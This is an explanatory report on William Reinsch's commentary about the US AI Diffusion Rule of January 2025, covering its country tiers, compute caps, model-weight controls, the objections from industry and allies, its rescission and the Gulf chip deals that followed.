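# William Reinsch on the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal in 2025

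## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and who is William Reinsch?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that the Biden administration released on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but it exempted 18 close allies, limited how much computing power most other countries could buy, and kept existing barriers against China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also placed the first US export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule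 and not enforce it.

William Alan Reinsch, who ran the US export control system under President Clinton, wrote about the rule and its withdrawal in a weekly trade column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The columns are short and cover all of trade policy. He has said much less about the rule than about chip controls in general.

### Reinsch's career

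Reinsch began his career on Capitol Hill, where he worked from 1973 to 1993, according to the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business association he later led. He spent most of that time as senior legislative assistant to Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and then to Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a West Virginia Democrat. In the Clinton administration, he was under secretary of commerce for export administration. He administered and enforced export controls and anti-boycott laws, and monitored the condition of the defense industry. His bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, wrote the AI Diffusion Rule a quarter of a century later.

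Reinsch then went to work for exporters as president of the NFTC, a post he held from April 2001 to May 2016, according to the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, where he was later a fellow. The council represented some 200 companies on trade policy, export finance and international tax. From 2001 to 2016 he also sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress.

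At CSIS he held the Scholl Chair in International Business, wrote the column and co-hosted the podcast *The Trade Guys* with Scott Miller. He retired from CSIS in March 2026 but continued the column. His *Where Is Congress?*, dated April 1, 2026, appeared under his new title, non-resident senior adviser. His CSIS biography page, *William Alan Reinsch*, lists a column from November 24, 2026, and a podcast episode from the day before that was partly about export controls on remote access to chips.

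### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

Under US export controls, BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and specifies which destinations require an export license for each item. A license is government permission to send the item to a given buyer or country. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It announces in advance whether applications face a "presumption of approval," meaning the exporter can expect a license unless something is wrong with the deal, or a "presumption of denial," meaning the exporter can expect a refusal. A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions. The controls also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and many foreign products that depend on US technology. This is important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the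 advanced ones.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a license for sending advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It had concluded that China could use them to modernize its military, design weapons and run mass surveillance. The second round of controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the license requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated.

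The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) traces the worldwide rule to that second round. US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting AI chips through foreign cloud services, or using shell companies to build data centers in countries that could still import the chips. So the Emirates now needed licenses, which took months to negotiate. The Emirati technology company G42 got its Nvidia chips only after selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and partnering with Microsoft. The Biden administration liked the outcome but did not want to repeat the process country by country, so it looked for a standard procedure to replace parts of it.

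The rule's preamble also reflects a second line of thinking. The earlier controls were based on a judgment that certain governments could do harm with even a few advanced chips. Over the following year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies considered what others could do with very large numbers of chips. Training a leading AI model takes a large cluster of chips, so BIS decided to control where such clusters went.

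### Three groups of countries

Commentators call the rule's country groups tiers. Tier 1 consisted of the 18 close allies. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Little changed for companies from these places, which could buy the most advanced chips in any quantity without a license once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough of them to train a top-end model. This exception also depended on ownership, so a data center in France with a Chinese or an Indian parent company did not qualify.

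Tier 3 consists of the arms-embargoed countries plus Macau. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub lists two dozen of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The presumption of denial remained in place for these countries, whatever the quantity.

All other countries, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, fell into Tier 2, and most of the rule's provisions concern this group. BIS measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a score that rises with a chip's speed and the bit length of the numbers it handles. The new license requirement applied to chips with a score of 4,800 or more, and to some slower but denser ones. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, scores about 15,800. Most people discussed the rule's limits in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each limit by the H100's score.

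The Tier 2 limits did not apply to chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as high-end gaming graphics cards. To avoid disrupting supply chains, BIS also exempted shipments to private companies that develop, manufacture or store chips.

### How a Tier 2 country could get chips

The compute cap was 790 million TPP per country. That is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a compliance guide by Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas. The cap was a single allowance for 2025 through 2027, and chips that broke or left the country no longer counted toward it. Until a country reached its cap, BIS would review license applications under a presumption of approval. After that, it would refuse them. Exporters had to attach a purchase order for the actual goods, and a license would normally last one year. BIS could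 raise the cap by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

Small orders did not count toward a country's cap. Any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS. Sales through distributors did not qualify. Since the allowance renewed every January, a single company could in principle have collected about 5,100 H100-equivalents this way over the three years.

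For larger quantities, BIS relied on validated end users, companies it approves in advance to receive controlled chips under set security conditions. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule split the status into two categories.

A *universal* validated end user had to come from the United States or a Tier 1 country. One authorization would let it build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The obvious candidates were the big cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A US provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in one Tier 2 country, more than that country's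 entire cap.

The status of *national* validated end user was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3, though its main use was for companies from Tier 2. According to DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025), a company needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate. In each it received an allocation of its own, which grew by the quarter:

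| Period | Limit per company, per country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents, about |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1st quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, 2nd quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, 3rd quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, 4th quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, 4th quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
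| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are running totals that include chips from earlier quarters. BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several national validated end users could operate in the same country, each with the full allocation.

Chips imported by a national validated end user did not count against the host country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* illustrates this with an imaginary "company ABC". Until ABC is validated, every chip it imports under a license uses up part of its host country's cap. Once it becomes a national validated end user, it stops applying for licenses and draws on its own allocation. In return, validated companies had to meet demanding conditions on cybersecurity, personnel and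 supply chains, including FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. They also had to disclose their business ties with governments and militaries in Tier 3 countries.

### One company, three orders

Take a data center company in India, with Indian owners and no validated status, that wants H100s.

The company starts with an order for 1,500 chips, which total about 23.7 million TPP. This is under the small-order limit, so the company can buy them without a license if it orders directly from the exporter and has not used up its allowance for the year. The order does not count against India's cap.

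Next the company wants 10,000 chips, or about 158 million TPP. That is too many for the small-order exception, so the exporter applies for a license and can expect to get one if India is still under its cap. The order uses 20 percent of the cap, so five such orders, from any mix of Indian companies, would exhaust it. If the Indian government had secured a doubled cap, the order would use 10 percent.

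An order for 100,000 chips comes to about 1,580 million TPP, twice the national cap, so it would use all of India's cap even if India had secured a doubled one. In practice the company therefore has to become a national validated end user, which would keep the order from counting against India's cap. The allocation for that status reaches 100,000 chips only in the last quarter of 2025, so the company could receive only part of the order before then. It could instead rent capacity from a universal validated end user, but under the 7 percent limit a provider would need about 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 100,000 in India.

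### The control on model weights

BIS controlled model weights separately from chips because weights are a computer file. A country that wants many chips has to import physical objects, but a thief who gets hold of the file can copy it anywhere in moments and remove the developer's safeguards.

The control applied to closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need nearly four months to reach that threshold. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model had exceeded the threshold when the rule came out.

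Above the threshold, an exporter needed a license to send weights abroad, with a presumption of denial outside Tier 1. The main exception let companies from the United States and Tier 1 store their own models in any country outside Tier 3 if they followed set security measures. The control also covered the weights of models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

BIS did not restrict open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted modest further training of an open model. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too, on the reasoning that nobody would have cause to steal them, so in effect the threshold would rise whenever open models improved. The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a customer in a Tier 2 country could keep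 sending questions to a model in a US data center.

### Purposes and timetable

The government had several aims, which were somewhat in tension. The first was to keep the most capable AI away from hostile states and other malicious actors, who might use it to develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. BIS pointed to diversion, in which exported goods are passed on to a buyer or country not allowed to have them, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The government also wanted the most advanced models and largest clusters to spread in stages, so that it could study the risks of each generation before the next one went abroad.

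The second aim was about where the industry would be located. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release for the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the controls would not stifle innovation or US technological leadership, and that partner countries would broadly share in the benefits. In the rule's preamble, BIS accepted that US developers might have to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy foreign companies could obtain many chips.

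BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which has legal force before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect when it was released on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 15. The public then had 120 days to comment, until May 15, when exporters also had to start complying. Companies could use the new exceptions immediately. The last deadline, for some of the security measures protecting model weights, was January 15, 2026.

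## What did Reinsch, industry and allies object to in January 2025?

In *Process Fouls and Consultations*, a CSIS column he wrote as Donald Trump was taking office, Reinsch objected to how the Biden administration made the AI Diffusion Rule. He did not say whether he thought the rule was good policy. A letter that six business groups had sent to President Biden prompted the column.

In the letter, the National Foreign Trade Council's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), dated January 13, 2025, the groups complained about a rule on AI diffusion "published earlier today", meaning the AI Diffusion Rule. They also asked Biden to stop a second rule, not yet published, that would tighten controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. The signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the National Foreign Trade Council, which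 Reinsch used to lead. He does not mention this in the column, though he does say that he used to represent companies, some of them from this sector.

### Reinsch's argument

Reinsch thought industry's complaints about a lack of consultation were "more than routine" this time, though he noted that business never believes the government has consulted it enough. Industry groups also accused the administration of rushing out as many regulations as it could before it left office. Reinsch saw some truth in that charge because BIS had issued so many rules in the preceding weeks.

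The rush worried Reinsch partly because BIS rules are so complex. He put this one at around 160 pages, presumably in the typescript that BIS posted online, since the printed version is 41 pages in the Federal Register. Its drafters have to avoid both under-controlling, which lets adversaries get dangerous technology, and over-controlling, which hurts US industry, so exact wording and definitions matter a lot. They always make mistakes, and the companies that have to comply find them quickly. Reinsch doubted that anyone who had worked at BIS would call close consultation with industry unimportant.

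He also worried about the change of administration. He expected BIS's rules to outlast most Biden regulations because they dealt with China and largely matched what he thought Trump would want. If the new administration did want to amend them, it would first have to bring in senior people with the right expertise, and until then nobody would act on companies' complaints. He therefore thought Biden's officials should have moved more slowly, consulted more and left the rules for their successors.

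That forecast was wrong about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration disowned within four months. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security also told Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that a full repeal was unlikely. Reinsch's colleague Barath Harithas wrote in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it. The error weakens Reinsch's argument that a hasty rule does most damage when nobody is around to fix it, but it doesn't affect his point about complexity.

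In the column, Reinsch also repeated a proposal he had pressed on the government for years without success. Companies that make controlled goods usually ignore purchase inquiries from suspicious buyers because they know they could never get a license. Reinsch wanted companies to pass these inquiries on to the government, which would learn what the buyers were after and which channels they were using. In return, it could warn companies about risky partners. He says officials reply that they already do this, which he calls "simply not true". Companies refer the idea to their lawyers, who demand that the Justice Department promise not to prosecute over anything the company hands over, and he sees no chance of that.

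Reinsch writes that too much consultation slows decisions and leaves companies uncertain, while too little produces costly mistakes and encourages authoritarianism. These points concern procedure, and the column does not judge the three tiers, the compute cap or the control on model weights. Reinsch notes that the six groups also opposed the substance of the rule, but he does not discuss those objections. When he says that BIS's rules fitted Trump's expected policies, he is predicting what would happen to them, not endorsing them.

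### Did BIS consult, and could it have waited?

The six groups said that BIS had neither published a proposal for comment nor consulted industry or academia. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, however, told reporters that her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months and had considered private-sector input each time.

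Both sides may be partly right. The semiconductor association later complained of a lack of "formal" consultation, which does not rule out private conversations. Industry knew roughly what was coming. On December 20, 2024, five technology associations attacked the country caps in a letter to the White House, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), more than three weeks before BIS published them. But they were working from reports of the rule, and companies cannot check definitions they have not seen. A published draft would have been a better way to catch the kind of error that worried Reinsch than eight months of meetings.

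The administration had the stronger case on compliance dates. The six groups wrote that the late regulations "call for immediate compliance", and Reinsch quoted the passage without correcting it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had delayed compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule so that companies could study it and comment first. Stoddart (2025), in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, reported that Raimondo called 120 days a very long comment period and said she fully expected the next administration to make changes. The timetable was still flawed, because comments closed on the day compliance began, which left BIS no time to revise the rule. The semiconductor association filed a month early for that reason.

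Reinsch advised leaving the rule to Trump's team, but a senior official told reporters that US models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and that delay would lead to "significant stockpiling" of chips, including by China. The official cited the Chinese company Huawei, which had stockpiled years' worth of chips for its telecom base stations before it came under strict US controls. Axios' *Commerce unveils global AI export controls* (2025) reported a similar warning that if Trump froze the rule, China would stockpile hardware and try to set up computing facilities in third countries that it could use remotely.

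This argument directly answers Reinsch's advice, and the column does not address it. But it is weaker than it first appears, because BIS left buyers four months between publication and compliance. The AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep the rule, wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that Chinese firms were already stockpiling aggressively ahead of the May deadline. Its firmest figures are for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, compared with about a million shipped in all of 2024. Buyers evidently do hurry when they expect a control, and a longer consultation would have added to the four months they already had.

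### The chip industry's case

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, objected to the rule's substance as well as the procedure in the comment it filed with BIS on April 15. It called the rule flawed and asked for a "significant rethink".

The association wanted BIS to drop the new tiers and use the country groups it already has for its other controls, which include two groups of low-risk countries. A new list meant new compliance work for companies, foreign governments and BIS. BIS made its own list because it wanted countries that had taken steps against diversion and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The rule's defenders have published little about why the existing groups could not serve that purpose.

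The association also disputed BIS's claim that the rule dealt only with the "starkest risks" and left most AI technology alone. In its view, the rule put a worldwide licensing system on "mainstream computing products", including consumer goods and older chips already used in fields such as education and agriculture. The rule exempted gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centers, but Tim Teter of Nvidia told Axios' *What's next for global AI export controls* (2025) that the exemptions created a "legal morass" because the rule left key terms about data center chips undefined. BIS had therefore dealt with the worst of this objection on paper, but had left the kind of drafting problem Reinsch had in mind.

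Officials also answered that the small-order exception covered the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. That may be true of the number of orders, but the number is a poor measure of their share of computing power. The association added that the limit would soon be out of date, since some members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years. Harithas calculated that 1,700 H100s would equal only about 450 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The limit would still allow a buyer the same computing power, but it would shrink relative to what everyone else is buying.

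The association's sharpest objections were to the compute cap, which would be the same for India and Luxembourg although India has some 2,000 times as many people. It predicted that companies would apply early and for more than they needed, if only to keep rivals out, because BIS would approve applications until the cap ran out. It also warned that BIS could count a chip more than once if the chip passed through several countries during manufacture. In the association's example, BIS would count 0.9 million TPP of computing power as 2.7 million. The exemption for companies that make or store chips seems to address much of this problem, since shipments under it do not count toward the caps.

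Validated companies got their own allocations, which arguably made India's cap less important. But according to Harithas, companies from Tier 2 would find the security requirements for validation harder to meet than the big US cloud providers would, and even a short wait could hurt them, because data center owners borrow heavily and need paying customers at once. Many would end up leasing their buildings to the US providers. The semiconductor association called the likely result a "global oligopoly".

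Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) reached the same conclusion. A universal validated end user could place up to 25 percent of its computing power outside Tier 1, but no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Three countries at that limit would nearly use up the 25 percent, so each provider would concentrate on three large markets, and most of the roughly 150 countries in the middle tier would get little.

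The trade groups also doubted that BIS had the staff to run such a system. An official replied that it had enough resources, though it could use more. That answer seemed less convincing by April, when the Trump administration had decided to cut the bureau's budget for the year by 10.5 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*. Anthropic, on the other side of the debate, also asked for more enforcement funding.

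### Smuggling through third countries

Some in the industry said that the rule would do nothing for national security and questioned why it limited 150 countries to keep chips from one. Defenders answered that China was getting its chips through those countries. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China (2025), had urged Raimondo on January 2 to go ahead with the rule, arguing that Chinese evasion was global and needed a "global answer". They added that "reasonable minds can differ" on whether the rule had to be so complex.

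Anthropic made the same case at greater length. Chinese firms, it wrote, set up shell companies in third countries faster than US agencies can track them, and a worldwide license requirement would close off that route. (Anthropic had a commercial interest here, as the chipmakers did on the other side. It described US AI labs as short of chips, and limits on exports would leave more of them at home.)

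The first of its two main examples is stronger. Prosecutors in Singapore, a Tier 2 country, alleged a $390 million scheme to supply the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips. The rule's small-order exception allowed one buyer about $40 million worth of H100s a year, so a scheme that size would have needed a license or around ten front companies. In the second example, a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips to China over three years. Those chips were worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost around $25,000, so they were not top AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where the rule let companies buy without a license.

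Anthropic saw the small-order exception as a smuggling risk and wanted BIS to lower the limit, the opposite of what the chipmakers asked for. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also defended controls on computing power in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, but it was already looking ahead to a "streamlined successor" to the rule. It blamed much of the leakage on poor enforcement and recommended technology that can verify where a chip is. It accepted that overly broad or complex rules could strain relations with allies.

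The smuggling argument shows that a worldwide rule had a security purpose, contrary to the charge that it had none. It is a much weaker justification for this particular rule, because a plain license requirement for Tier 2 countries would also have made the shipments visible, without equal caps or a new list of favored allies.

### Allies outside Tier 1

The list of favored allies caused the most offense abroad. One European official texted Semafor, "W.T.F." The semiconductor association complained that BIS had "inexplicably" put more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, in Tier 2. The correct figure is 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal.

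Harithas suggested that Washington wanted loyal allies whose export controls and enforcement also resembled its own, and that it regarded some friendly countries in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. That would explain the list, but it would probably not satisfy Poland, which had strongly supported US security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine.

The rule's defenders partly conceded this objection. Anthropic recommended that countries with strong data center security and technology controls be able to change tiers, and that Tier 2 governments sign agreements against smuggling in exchange for more chips. The proposal built on an existing provision that let BIS raise a country's cap in return for government assurances. It would have given Poland a way to move up a tier, but Poland would have had to negotiate for the access France received automatically.

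### Would capped countries turn to China?

The five technology associations had predicted in December that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an attempt to hold them back, and might then turn to other suppliers, "including Chinese state-linked companies eager to fill the void". The semiconductor association repeated the argument in April, citing the overseas expansion of Alibaba's cloud business and a new Huawei data center in Egypt.

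In the short run China had few AI chips to export. Anthropic calculated that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Harithas also thought Huawei could not fill the gap soon. He cited projections that by the end of 2025 China would have produced 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips, while US companies would have deployed 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, and that the US companies' chips would be more powerful. China would probably keep most of the chips it made.

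Harithas did not think that settled the matter, and his paper gives the most detailed account here of how Tier 2 countries might respond. Reinsch's column does not discuss the question. Harithas expected these countries to accept the rule in public, use up their caps and look for alternatives. He saw a "Third Way", in which a group of them would build their own computing systems rather than try to join Tier 1 or drift toward China, as was usually assumed. These systems would be well short of the best but good enough for ordinary business and industrial uses. The countries might pool their chip allowances across a region, or jointly design specialized chips on RISC-V, an open standard that no single company controls.

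He also thought the rule would push them toward open models, which it did not restrict. They would struggle to train the largest ones because they would have to rent the computing power, and a cloud provider could not know in advance whether a customer would publish the weights. But they could build on existing open models, and many of the best came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A country could therefore come to depend on Chinese AI without buying any Huawei chips, and Anthropic's comparison of chips is not relevant to that kind of dependence.

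Harithas expected the rule to hurt Malaysia most, because the country's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Countries in the Gulf and Central Asia that already needed a license for every chip might have been better off, since small orders would no longer require one. Harithas wanted to amend the rule rather than scrap it. He proposed a new "Tier 2A" with higher caps and faster validation for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and would agree to enforce export controls more strictly.

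## How did Reinsch judge the policy that followed the withdrawal in May 2025?

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. President Trump toured the Gulf that week, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates struck deals for large numbers of US AI chips. Reinsch wrote about the deals soon afterwards in a CSIS column, *Export Controls*. He thought selling US chips widely was the right policy, but that the administration was applying it to the wrong countries. The column does not assess the rescission or mention the AI Diffusion Rule.

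### The withdrawal and the rule's legal status

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Industry and allies had been making these objections since January. Jeffery Kessler, who held the modern version of Reinsch's old job, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised to share US AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" but did not name any. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement rule.

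BIS also issued three guidance documents that day. The first concerned the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), it relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in goods they know were exported in breach of US controls. The second dealt with US chips that train or run Chinese AI models, and the third with protecting supply chains against diversion. The administration had given up worldwide licensing, but it still wanted to keep US chips from China and to discourage other countries from buying Huawei's.

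The AI Diffusion Rule legally remained in place for another 18 months, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to review the announcement. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote it down. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress. It told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule and had informed the public how it would use its enforcement discretion in the meantime.

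GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, accepted that an agency may decide which violations to pursue first. But Commerce had set aside the whole rule for everyone, and GAO concluded that this policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case and a company that had relied on the press release might still face enforcement.

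The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026 and took effect that day. BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the license exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

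### The Gulf deals

The UAE's plans were the most ambitious. During Trump's visit it unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which will be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. The campus centers on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with US partners, using Nvidia's GB300 chips. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that a preliminary agreement could allow the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported in *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed to buy "several hundred thousand" chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD.

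Reinsch wrote of "millions" of chips and said most of the buyers were US companies. His total is higher than these reports support, unless he was counting several years of purchases. His description of the buyers fits the UAE better than Saudi Arabia, where the state's fund was the main customer.

Commerce waited until November 2025 to authorize exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, according to Hancock. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. By the conversion that Harithas used, 35,000 GB300s are worth about 130,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the two countries' combined caps would have been about 100,000 for 2025 through 2027. The caps would not necessarily have blocked the sale, because G42 and Humain could have applied to become national validated end users, but they would have had to meet the security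 conditions first.

Reinsch believed the impetus for the deals came from David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar. Sacks argued that the United States should encourage the rest of the world to use its chips, because countries that could not get them would turn to China and the United States would lose its lead in AI. At an event in Saudi Arabia, he said Washington needed its friends "to want to build on our tech". Once a country has built its data centers and software around one supplier's chips, switching is expensive, so early sales can decide a market for years. The policy, called "flood the zone" for short, is to export US AI technology so widely that it becomes the world standard.

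### Reinsch's column

Reinsch begins with the old dilemma between controlling exports too little and controlling them too much. He argues that too much control hurts US companies by cutting the revenue that pays for their next generation of technology, so a control meant to protect a technological lead can erode it. Most administrations have dealt with this by examining license applications one at a time and writing complicated regulations to separate fairly harmless technologies from dangerous ones. Reinsch thinks they have done "a pretty good job", given that some leakage is unavoidable because companies make mistakes or fail to check their customers, and some criminals specialize in getting hold of controlled goods.

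Reinsch had become gloomier by the time he retired from CSIS the following spring. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that neither over-controlling nor under-controlling works.

The quality of the debate bothers Reinsch more than the dilemma itself. People who favor tighter controls argue that exporting an item "could" harm national security. Their opponents answer that the chance of this is close to zero, but they often lose because they cannot prove that nothing bad will ever happen. Neither side has to estimate how likely the harm is or compare it with the cost of the control.

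That is a good description of how a list of controls grows, but it doesn't explain May 2025, when the side that wanted to export won easily. Reinsch also doesn't apply his complaint about "could" to Sacks, who argued that if Washington refused to sell, customers could go to China and the United States could lose its lead. That claim needs a probability too, and for 2025 it was likely low, because Harithas and Anthropic had both concluded that China would have few good AI chips to spare for export in the near term.

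Reinsch finds Sacks's argument "remarkably similar" to one made in the late 1990s debate over encryption exports, when Reinsch ran the export control bureau. People who wanted to relax those controls argued that foreign countries were determined to buy encryption anyway, and that the US economy and US security would benefit if they bought American.

The cases of encryption and AI chips are similar in logic, but the goods are very different. Encryption is largely software, which competent programmers abroad can write and copy for free. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, all within reach of US controls, so refusing to sell chips holds a buyer back for longer than refusing to sell encryption did. The parallel gets stronger over time as Chinese chipmakers catch up, and Reinsch endorses Sacks on roughly those terms. He agrees that the United States should secure its technological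 leadership "over the long term", which includes trying to dominate the market for the most advanced products.

Reinsch calls Sacks "naive" for trusting Saudi Arabia and the UAE as customers. CSIS has used "trusted partner" for a country that the United States can rely on in its supply chains, and Reinsch asks whether the two countries qualify. He reports that people in export control enforcement would say no, because they regard both as "notorious sieves" and expect technology sent there to reach Russia or China through several intermediaries. Both governments want good relations with Washington and Beijing, which are each pressing them to choose. Reinsch grants that this policy may be rational for them, but says it gives Washington little reason for confidence. He wants the government to keep analyzing exports case by case and country by country.

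### Do chips leak from the Gulf?

Reinsch's argument depends mostly on his claim about sieves, which he supports only with the opinion of unnamed enforcement officials, without cases or quantities. Their opinion is worth something, since they see intelligence that the public does not, and he has known people in that line of work for decades. But he says that technology exports to the two countries will more likely than not end up in Russia or China, which is a much bolder claim than that chips could leak.

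It also fits poorly with what he had said a few weeks earlier in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, an interview recorded on April 18, 2025. Reinsch did not discuss the AI Diffusion Rule there, but he did explain how he would judge enforcement. The "greatest mistake", he said, is to expect it to be 100 percent effective. If Iran needs 100,000 centrifuges for a nuclear program, a government that tries to stop every one will fail, but it might hold Iran to 25,000, make them cost five times as much and stretch the program from three years to ten. By that standard, what matters in the Gulf is how many chips would leak and how much trouble China would have getting them, and calling a country a sieve doesn't establish either.

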